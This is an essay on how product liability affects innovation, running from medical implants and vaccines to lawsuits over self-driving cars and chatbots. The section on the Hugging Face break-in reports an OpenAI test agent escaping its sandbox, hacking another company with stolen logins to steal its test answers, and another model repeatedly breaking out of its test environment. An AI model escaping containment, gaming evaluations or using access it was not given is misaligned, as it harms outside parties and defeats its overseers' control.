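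In 1987 the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder interviewed 101 senior executives at the largest listed American companies. Geistfeld reports that more than half of the companies had added safety features because of liability, and more than half had increased their research spending. About a fifth had decided against launching a new product, though nobody checked whether those products were any good. Executives had an interest in complaining about lawsuits, so their answers about safety features are probably more reliable than their answers about unlaunched products.

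Studies of large firms can also miss work that those firms have moved elsewhere. Geistfeld describes research finding that wider liability seemed to have increased the number of small corporations in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. A large company that expects a product to cause widespread harm many years later has a reason to leave it to a small firm with few assets to lose in a lawsuit. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and moving the work may also make product research more expensive.

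### Caps on what doctors owe

A change in state law offers a better test, because states that kept their old rules provide a comparison. From the 1980s on, many states capped damages for pain and suffering in patients' malpractice suits against doctors. In a 2017 study of the years 1985 to 2005, Galasso and Luo found that introducing a cap was associated with a 15% fall in a state's medical-device patents.

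Some legal scholars had expected lower liability to encourage doctors to adopt new technology. According to a Cato Institute research brief, they argued that high awards and courts' reliance on customary practice could make doctors reluctant to do so. But many devices help doctors avoid mistakes, and lower liability can reduce demand for them. Suppose a monitor prevents one malpractice claim in every 1,000 operations, and the average claim costs $300,000. The monitor saves the hospital and its insurer $300 per operation. If a cap cuts the average claim to $200,000, the saving falls to $200. A monitor that costs $250 per operation then no longer pays for itself, and its inventor loses a customer despite never having been likely to be sued.

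The pattern of the fall fits this explanation. Patenting fell most in the fields of medicine where doctors faced the most claims. The number of very good and very bad patents didn't fall, so most of the lost inventions were probably useful but unremarkable. Losing a few of them may have done no harm, since doctors who fear lawsuits order tests that do patients little good, and some inventions are equipment for those tests.

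The study compares states, but a company in one state can sell its devices in all of them, so a local cap should matter much only if inventors work closely with nearby doctors. States also tend to pass caps when malpractice insurance is getting more expensive, so those with caps may differ from other states in ways that also affect patents.

Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that reforms limiting liability prevented 24,000 accidental deaths, not counting road deaths, between 1981 and 2000. They argued that this was partly because lower liability makes doctors and safety products cheaper, so people use them more. This estimate and the finding of fewer patents could both be right, because a cap can make existing treatment easier to get while reducing the reward for inventing something better.

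### Why the suppliers of implant materials left

Vitek's jaw implants broke into fragments and damaged patients' bones, so the suits against Vitek were the kind that product liability exists for. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients and their spouses filed 651 suits against its supplier, DuPont, and it was these suits that harmed innovation.

Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. DuPont spent about $61,000 defending each suit, equal to its revenue from about 1.2 million implants.

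DuPont could not realistically have charged implant makers enough to cover such legal costs. A higher price would also have been hard to enforce, because wholesalers distributed materials like these too, and implant makers could have bought them from someone who had paid the ordinary price. DuPont could have required its customers to promise to cover any legal costs, but a small company's promise is worth little once the company is bankrupt.

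In Galasso and Luo's model, liability leads a supplier to raise its price or, if the expected legal loss is large enough, to stop selling. Suppose the material costs nothing to make, and implant makers buy a quantity 1 − p at price p. Without liability, the supplier maximizes profit by charging 1/2 and sells a quantity of 1/2. If each unit sold brings an expected legal loss of l, the best price rises to (1 + l)/2 and sales fall to (1 − l)/2. At a loss of 0.5, the price is 0.75 and sales are half what they were. Once l reaches 1, the most any buyer would pay, the supplier stops selling to implant makers.

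A supplier gives up very little by leaving the implant market if it can sell the same material to other industries. Polymers for implants brought in about $1 for every $20,000 that these materials earned elsewhere, so DuPont lost almost nothing by leaving. A company that made only implant materials would have had a strong reason to stay and fight lawsuits, since leaving would have meant closing.

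Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60% of material suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The refusals affected products unrelated to jaw implants, such as heart valves and pacemakers. A Medtronic executive quoted by Brookings said some manufacturers would not even sell computer chips for implanted devices.

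### Measuring the missing implants

Galasso and Luo studied how this affected innovation using 46,645 US medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995. They sorted the patents into narrow technical classes, treated a class as affected if at least 80% of its patents were for implants, and compared the affected classes with other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products had failed and their makers faced lawsuits over them.

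Before 1990, the average implant class produced 0.52 fewer patents a year than the average class of other devices. From 1990 onwards, the other classes averaged 2.06 patents a year, so implant classes would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They averaged 0.56 less than that, a shortfall of 36%. This is measured against the trend in other devices, so it is larger than any fall in the actual number of implant patents. The shortfall began in 1990 and had roughly quadrupled by 1995, as more suppliers left.

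Several other things could have caused such a shortfall, and the economists tested the main ones:

- Patients might have become afraid of implants, but implant operations did not become less common relative to other operations.
- Implant makers might have feared lawsuits against themselves. Foreign makers faced the same American courts when they sold in the United States, but could more easily buy materials abroad, and their patents held up better.
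- Companies might have moved their researchers to other devices, but this could explain at most 17% of the effect.

Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new implants in the riskiest class also fell, by about half on the economists' preferred estimate. Patenting fell among companies of every size, but least among the six largest, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better guarantees. Even the most frequently cited patents became rarer, so the damage extended beyond marginal ideas. The suppliers' own polymer research didn't decline, since most of their customers were in other industries.

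Galasso and Luo value the missing pacemakers, heart catheters and artificial knees and hips at $11.9 billion a year, or $4.1 billion if hospitals would have used them less widely. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because both rely on estimates of what devices were worth two decades later and don't fully count the injuries that fewer new implants may have prevented. The main result looks much more reliable, and it remains in the published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022). A University of Toronto institute and Canada's social science research council funded the work.

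### What Congress changed in 1998

The law on suppliers' liability had barely changed when they left the market. American courts generally did not hold a supplier liable if its material was sound and it had no part in designing the finished product. DuPont had relied on this rule for decades, but it had no cheap way to get lawsuits dismissed.

The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protects suppliers of materials and parts for implants as long as they do not help design, test or make the implant and the material is not defective. A supplier that meets these conditions can ask the judge to dismiss the case before the expensive stages of a lawsuit. The implant maker remains fully liable. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it in five cases and won all five.

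Implant patents by American companies caught up with patents for other devices about four or five years after the Act. The evidence that the Act caused this recovery is weaker than the evidence that liability caused the original fall, because implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better insurance. Implant patents did not rise above their old level relative to other devices, so companies apparently never made up for the inventions they had missed.

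Under the Act, patients can no longer seek compensation from a rich supplier when the implant maker is bankrupt. This loss is probably small, since the earlier patients won nothing from DuPont at trial.

### Companies sued over their own devices

DuPont had not made the implants, so its experience is weak evidence about companies sued over products they designed. Galasso and Luo (2026) studied such companies in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*. The 2024 version covers 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and the largest groups of suits against them, which federal courts had combined for joint handling. Canada's research council also funded this study.

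While such litigation was under way, which took seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type. Competitors that sold the same type of device also applied less often, though the drop was smaller. The effect did not spread to other types of device. The companies' patenting did not slow, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended.

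As with cars, a company may hold back a new design because lawyers could use it as evidence against the old one. Lawsuits also take money and managers' time. But a dangerous device might have hurt a company's plans even if nobody had sued, so Galasso and Luo looked for things that changed the number of lawsuits without directly changing the devices.

Two comparisons involving medical devices confirmed that litigation delays new products. The first used a database in which the FDA collected reports of problems with about 100 types of device from 1999 to 2019. The FDA never opened it to the public, which made it harder for lawyers to discover those problems. The second used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that blocked many state-law suits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices dropped after the ruling.

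Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, with fewer reports of deaths and injuries, and companies also filed more safety patents. So the lawsuits delayed new products but improved them. However, these were leading companies that could survive seven years in court, and the study doesn't show whether a small firm would have recovered.

### Childhood vaccines

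Vaccines are the best-known case of manufacturers leaving a market because of lawsuits. In the early 1980s, American children received a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, called DTP. It often caused fever and occasionally caused seizures, and a 1982 television documentary claimed that it also caused permanent brain damage. Families filed nine suits against its makers from 1978 to 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year.

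Two of the three American companies that sold the DTP vaccine withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When production problems reduced supplies in 1984, federal health officials told doctors to postpone the later doses so that babies could have the first ones. According to a 1988 opinion of California's highest court, the price of a dose rose from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into a reserve for lawsuits.

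A vaccine that protects a child from whooping cough is worth far more than $11.40, so the economic model predicts that manufacturers will raise the price and keep selling it. Lederle did roughly that, and one of the companies that had left the market later returned. The others had left because their vaccine sales were too small to justify a risk that nobody could estimate. Vaccine makers also collect only part of what their product is worth, because a vaccinated child protects other children who pay nothing for that protection.

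Much of the liability was probably for harm that the DTP vaccine did not cause. In 2006, researchers tested 14 patients whose severe epilepsy and brain damage had been blamed on vaccination, and found that 11 had a genetic mutation that causes such epilepsy. In the model's terms, firms faced awards well above the true harm, or at least had good reason to fear them.

Congress replaced most of the suits with a compensation fund in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, and the fund started operating in 1988. A family must claim from the fund before suing, and does not have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If a child has a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays for care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. A family can refuse the award and sue,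 but the manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings.

A tax on each dose pays for all this. The tax on DTP was originally $4.56, compared with the $8 Lederle had been setting aside. Buyers still paid for injuries through the price, but manufacturers now faced a fixed charge instead of a liability that might be 200 times their sales. The fund has since paid out more than $5 billion.

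The economist Amy Finkelstein studied how vaccine research responded to the fund and to two other policies, a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and Medicare coverage of flu vaccines. Galasso and Luo report that the three policies together were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies worked by increasing vaccine sales, so the increase in trials can't be attributed to the fund alone.

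The Act may also have weakened one reason to improve old vaccines. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all suits claiming that a vaccine's design should have been safer. Two justices objected that, under this reading, nobody would make manufacturers adopt better designs. American infants began receiving a milder whooping cough vaccine in 1996, but Japan had used one since 1981. Some of that delay came before the Act, when companies could still be sued, and regulators also wanted large trials first.

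Other products with modest sales left the market, and Congress did not act to save them. Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in 1983. Viscusi, Moore and Albright report in *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* that the drug's legal costs had nearly equalled its annual sales before the company lost a case. Large studies found no link between the drug and birth defects, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

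The withdrawal of the Copper-7, a contraceptive device, is a less clear loss. Viscusi writes that its maker, Searle, spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four suits, and dropped the product because its annual sales were only $11 million. But in 1988 a Minnesota jury awarded $8.75 million to a woman left infertile by the device. Another copper contraceptive went on sale in the United States that year.

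### Venture capital after the Cablevision ruling

Studies of patents and product withdrawals mostly concern established companies. Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied investment in young companies after a 2008 ruling reduced their exposure to copyright suits.

The cable company Cablevision wanted to let customers record programmes on its own computers instead of on a box at home. Film and television companies sued, and won in 2007. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008, reasoning that the customer made the copy by pressing the button, and that playing it back to that one customer was not a public performance. The ruling reassured other businesses that stored files for their customers.

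Lerner compared venture capital investment in cloud computing companies in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. In 2011 he estimated that the ruling had led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years. A later version of the study, written with Greg Rafert, also found that investment fell in France and Germany after courts there ruled against similar recording services.

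A trade association for technology companies commissioned the original study, and its members, such as Google, stood to gain from narrower copyright liability. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the comparison between America and Europe has problems too. The financial crisis reached its worst point about six weeks after the ruling and affected the two regions differently. Amazon had started renting out computing power in 2006, and American companies were already ahead before the ruling. Many cloud companies stored business records, which gave film studios no reason to sue.

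The French and German results make coincidence less likely, but the study counts only money invested and does not subtract any losses to copyright owners. Investors also found that they could not always rely on a favourable ruling. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, built its system around the Cablevision decision but lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt that November.

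### When companies improve the product and when they leave

| What changed | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liability costs differed between firms, 1980–84 | Large manufacturers with each other | Research 15% higher at average costs, but a negative effect at very high costs |
| States capped malpractice damages | States without new caps | 15% fewer device patents |
| Patients sued suppliers of implant materials | Other medical devices | 36% fewer implant patents |
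| Patients sued device makers | Device types without such suits | New products 40% less likely during the suits, but safer |
| Congress set up the vaccine fund, alongside two other policies | Diseases the policies did not affect | 2.5 times as many vaccine trials |
| The Cablevision ruling narrowed copyright liability | Cloud companies in Europe | $728 million to $1.3 billion of extra investment |

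Galasso and Luo's two studies found that patents fell when doctors' liability went down and when suppliers' liability went up. Liability had opposite effects because doctors and suppliers could respond to the risk in different ways. A doctor could make a lawsuit less likely by buying a better monitor, which gave inventors a reason to develop one. DuPont, a supplier, did not design, test or implant any devices, so it could reduce its risk only by refusing to sell.

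Device makers, an intermediate case, made their products safer but delayed new ones while the suits lasted. Vaccine makers could in principle improve their product too, but a new vaccine needed years of trials. They were also blamed for illnesses the old vaccine had not caused, and a safer design would not have protected them from that.

The withdrawals happened under several of the conditions in which theory predicts too much deterrence. Legal costs were out of proportion to sales for implant materials, vaccines and Bendectin, and were high even when the companies won. Nobody could predict the next verdict, so insurance was hard to buy or price. Most of the companies also had larger businesses to protect. Small aircraft partly fit this pattern, since Cessna could stop making piston aircraft and keep selling jets.

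Companies' expectations of the courts mattered as much as the formal rules. Garber (1993) concluded in the RAND study *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* that reformers have to consider how executives perceive the chance and cost of a lawsuit. Although the courts had sided with DuPont, its competitors left the market because of what they had seen happen to it.

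Publicity can also redirect research when manufacturers face hardly any liability. Brookings reports that after the CT scanner overdoses in Los Angeles, patent applications related to radiation safety more than doubled relative to other work on radiation imaging, even though courts had cleared the manufacturers. Some of the safety improvements that followed lawsuits over other devices may therefore have come from bad publicity. Lawsuits help spread bad news, so the effects of publicity and liability are hard to separate.

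Congress's remedies for implants and vaccines were also narrower than a general reduction in liability. Implant makers remained liable for defective implants, and vaccine buyers continued to pay for injuries through a tax on vaccines. The malpractice caps, by contrast, reduced what doctors owed for serious harm, so inventors had less reason to develop devices that prevent it.

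## AI products under existing liability law

No American statute gives AI companies an AI-specific immunity from liability, or a cap like the one that protected airlines. People hurt by a self-driving car or a chatbot can already sue under the ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and deceptive advertising, and dozens have. Their cases are the first direct evidence of how AI companies respond to liability, although most of the known payments are too small to have strained a large company's finances.

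### Automated driving

Two early self-driving ventures, at Uber and General Motors, ended after their cars hurt people, but lawsuits explain little of either ending.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum and kept its test cars off public roads for nine months.

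Uber kept its self-driving unit until December 2020, when it transferred the unit to Aurora, a start-up, in return for shares and also invested $400 million in Aurora. The unit had lost about $500 million in 2019, and the pandemic had since cut demand for rides. Even if the family received $20 million, that would equal only about two weeks of the unit's 2019 losses.

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its permits and later its funding. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials believed the company had held back video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere.

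General Motors ended its Cruise robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. A woman injured in a crash involving a Cruise car reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million, about 0.1% of what GM had spent. Fear of future claims may also have worried the board, but the business was already in trouble because it needed billions more before it could make a profit.

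### Tesla and the "innovation tax"

The largest known award over automated driving came from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. He bent down to find a dropped phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

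In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for an Autopilot crash. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

Tesla argued that the verdict would "chill innovation" (Fortune, 2025). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business and insurance groups, develops this argument and calls such liability an "innovation tax". The victims' lawyers had said the car also needed a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. According to the groups, none of these was standard in 2019. They fear that companies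 will add no safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

This is a real danger, and the groups are persuasive about the braking, which might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. They are less persuasive about the other two features, because Cadillac had sold a hands-free system since 2017 that watched the driver's face and worked only on mapped, divided highways. Following industry custom is also not a complete defence to negligence. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that tugboat owners could be negligent for lacking radios that few other tugs carried.

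The punitive damages are harder to judge. They bring Tesla's total bill to about 5.7 times its share of the harm. In the economic model, that multiple would be right if only about one in six people with a good claim won. Nobody knows the true figure, but Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, and the judge punished the company for this after an independent researcher recovered the data. A company that can hide evidence will pay for less of the harm it does, which is an argument for larger awards when it is caught.

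Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would leave Tesla owing about $172 million. Alabama and Georgia joined the request, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. Yet Uthmeier had sued OpenAI a month earlier, and Alabama began investigating the company soon afterward.

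The verdict has not visibly slowed Tesla so far, and the company has kept expanding its driverless taxi service. Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing in early 2026, but that was after the state's vehicle regulator threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars.

### When the company is the driver

A robotaxi company takes on most of the liability that human drivers usually bear, so it gains if its cars crash less. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of Waymo's insurance claims in December 2024. Waymo's cars produced nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have been expected to produce 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance.

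If an injury claim costs $30,000 on average, human drivers would generate about three cents of injury claims per mile, and Waymo about a quarter of a cent. Liability therefore rewards Waymo for being safer, as Galasso and Luo's model of research predicts, but the reward is tiny compared with fares of several dollars a mile. Waymo helped write the study, and two injury claims are too few to measure the rate precisely. An average is also a poor guide to the cost of the rare crash that ends in a $243 million verdict. Still, claims from ordinary accidents would not make a service this safe too expensive to run.

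In 2026, BMW and Mercedes-Benz paused the "eyes-off" systems they had sold, which let the driver look away from the road in some conditions, and went back to systems that require the driver to watch the road. Mercedes had said it would take responsibility for crashes that its eyes-off system caused. Both companies cited cost as the reason for the change, but Andy Kessler, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, blamed liability.

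The switch saves money either way, because it removes expensive sensors and puts most of the responsibility back on the driver. But Mercedes had accepted that responsibility when it launched the system in 2022, so liability was not new in 2026, and neither company is known to have paid a large claim. The systems also gave buyers little for their money. They worked only on certain motorways and at limited speeds, initially up to 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice meant traffic jams. Cost and weak demand seem to explain the switch better than liability does. Kessler could still be partly right if worry about liability kept the companies from offering something more useful.

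### Chatbots as products

The first question in suits over chatbots was whether a chatbot is a product. A victim usually has to prove negligence if it is only a service, but can also claim strict liability for a defect if it is a product.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after months of conversation with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) calls the ruling a "complete game-changer" because it treated the app as a product. That description is a little strong, since the ruling covers only design claims in this way and does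 not bind other courts. As in most car cases, a plaintiff must also show that a safer design was reasonable.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, because it had provided computing services and specialised chips that the app relied on. DuPont's experience with jaw implants shows the risk of allowing such claims. A cloud company earns very little from any one small chatbot firm and might refuse such customers if each could bring it years of litigation. *Bloomberg Law* advises suppliers to make customers promise to cover their legal costs, though such a promise would have done little for DuPont because Vitek went bankrupt. Google was a less innocent supplier than DuPont, however, because it had hired Character's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the start-up's technology.

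Character and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a trial, but the settlement left no appeals court ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) brings strict liability and negligence claims, each over both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

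Causation will probably decide many of these cases. When a brake is faulty, an engineer can often show that a sound one would have stopped the car, but no one can test whether a teenager would have lived without the chatbot. Jurors could also assign the teenager part of the blame, as they did the driver in the Tesla case, though they may be reluctant to blame a child who died.

In February 2026 a California court assigned twelve cases against OpenAI to one judge, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, as Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). A separate suit in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge refused to dismiss it or make it wait for the state cases, according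 to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and, according to the state Attorney General's complaint, wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were not.

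A state that sues for deception can win penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. State consumer laws often allow about $10,000 for each violation, so a court that counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations could impose $1 billion in penalties. New Mexico used the same kind of law to win its large verdict against Meta.

### What the companies changed

After the Raine suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts to parents when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress, as Metz reported for Bloomberg. By June 2026 it had also begun estimating users' ages and had barred advertising aimed at children, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In November 2025, Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

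The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but as with the Pinto recall, they were not the only pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots in September 2025, parents had testified to the Senate that month, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. The suits helped create some of that pressure, because Garcia and the Raines made the details of their cases public by suing.

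OpenAI kept teenagers as users and changed the product, while Character.AI withdrew its main feature from them. Character.AI was a much smaller company and said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up little revenue by excluding them. Craigslist made a similar choice when it closed its personal ads. Teenagers who used the app harmlessly lost more than the company did, and nobody has measured whether the ban prevented enough harm to outweigh their loss.

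### Whose words are they?

All these suits would be much weaker if Section 230 covered what a chatbot writes, as it covers what users post. No court had ruled on this by October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*). Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that the immunity often still applies when AI only extracts quotations or snippets from other people's pages, as a search engine does. A chatbot that composes a new answer looks more like an author.

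A company could argue that Section 230 protects its chatbot because courts have protected algorithms that process users' material neutrally, and the chatbot merely transforms what the user typed. But Character.AI never raised Section 230 in the Garcia case, which suggests that its lawyers thought the defence was weak. A chatbot company would also be asking courts to extend an immunity that they have been narrowing for social media companies in suits over product design.

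In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

An American court had reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The cases also differ in audience, since one journalist saw the statement about Walters, whereas a search summary can reach everyone who looks up a name.

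Bruce Schneier, a security expert who welcomes the German ruling, estimates that Google could be publishing 16,000 false summaries a second. He applies a 10% error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, but many searches show no summary, so the true number must be lower. Most errors harm nobody. Even at Schneier's rate of 500 billion errors a year, if one in ten million led to a claim and each claim cost $10,000, Google would owe $500 million a year, or about half a day of Alphabet's revenue. Google could reduce that amount by not writing summaries about named people. A small company that offered the same feature could afford fewer mistakes.

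Businesses that use chatbots can also be liable for what the chatbots tell customers. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded the customer about C$812. The decision seems clearly right, because otherwise a company could avoid keeping its promises by having software make them.

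### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system harmed a company that had never agreed to use it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The test environment should have been sealed, but the agent escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to its test. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

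Hugging Face had not sued by late July. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agent's records and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop testing models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could do so safely. They wrote that the agent had taken more than 17,000 hostile actions and used stolen or exposed logins on four other services, and that OpenAI had not known it was loose. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The eight states that sued in October cited the break-in, and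 Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents. California sued over the incident in November (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

A private suit would face two obstacles. The main American law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor, who warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A negligence claim does not require intent, and failing to seal a test environment seems like ordinary carelessness. But American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant, and a break-in of this sort may cause no injury or physical damage.

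Delangue has called the incident the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, which supports his request for a large industry-wide remedy. That description would help him less in court, because the more a harm looks like the machine's own doing, the harder it is to identify a person who failed to take care. He would do better there with what he said on television on 2 August, when he compared the agent to a dishwasher and said that engineers had made mistakes, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of the interview.

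Liability also came after the break-in and has cost OpenAI little so far. That July, before any state had sued over the break-in, the company paused another of its most capable models because the model kept finding ways out of its test environment.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers started to limit their exposure to AI well before courts had decided how much AI companies owed. Many ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so an insurer could cover AI risks without intending to. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had drafted an "absolute" exclusion for AI in some of its policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley and two other insurers, AIG and Great American, had asked regulators for permission to use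 such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time.

Other insurers saw a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when a chatbot or other AI tool goes wrong, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company started offering policies of up to $50 million. These products mainly suit businesses that use AI or build modest products with it. Insurers can use experience to price the risk that a shop's chatbot will promise the wrong refund, for example.

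In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for little more than one verdict like the one against Tesla. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Car crashes are mostly independent, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict next year's total quite well. One faulty update to an AI model could cause the same error at thousands of customers in a day. If 10,000 businesses each had a $1 million policy and the same model failure led them all to claim the full amount, insurers would owe $10 billion. An insurer can limit this risk by covering customers of different developers, but a few developers supply most of the leading models.

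The lack of insurance has not visibly driven the leading developers out of the market, because investors have been willing to give them far more money than insurers would. A hospital or a small software firm does not have that alternative, so if exclusions become common, it may drop AI tools long before OpenAI or Anthropic stops building models.

### Payouts beside revenue and progress

Most of the known payments are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies that owe them. The last column shows how long each company took to bring in the same amount.

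| Case | Known or reported amount | Time to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | C$812 | About a second |
| Pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car | $8 million to $12 million | About half an hour of General Motors' revenue |
| Tesla's Autopilot crash, on appeal | $243 million | About 22 hours |
| Authors' copyright suit against Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Between three and four months |
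| Character.AI and Google settlements | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Anthropic's payment is the exception. Authors sued the company for downloading pirated books to train its models. The judge ruled that training on books was lawful but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to the settlement in 2025, when its annualised revenue was about $5 billion. That September it announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

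Anthropic's settlement is the best evidence so far that a leading AI developer can survive a large payout. The evidence is limited because the payment settled a past wrong that Anthropic could avoid repeating by buying its books. Liability for a model's answers to users would recur every year and grow with the number of users.

AI models kept improving while these cases went on, and any slowdown the lawsuits caused was too small to see in the capabilities index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many tests. Epoch reported in 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, the month before Garcia filed her suit. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record.

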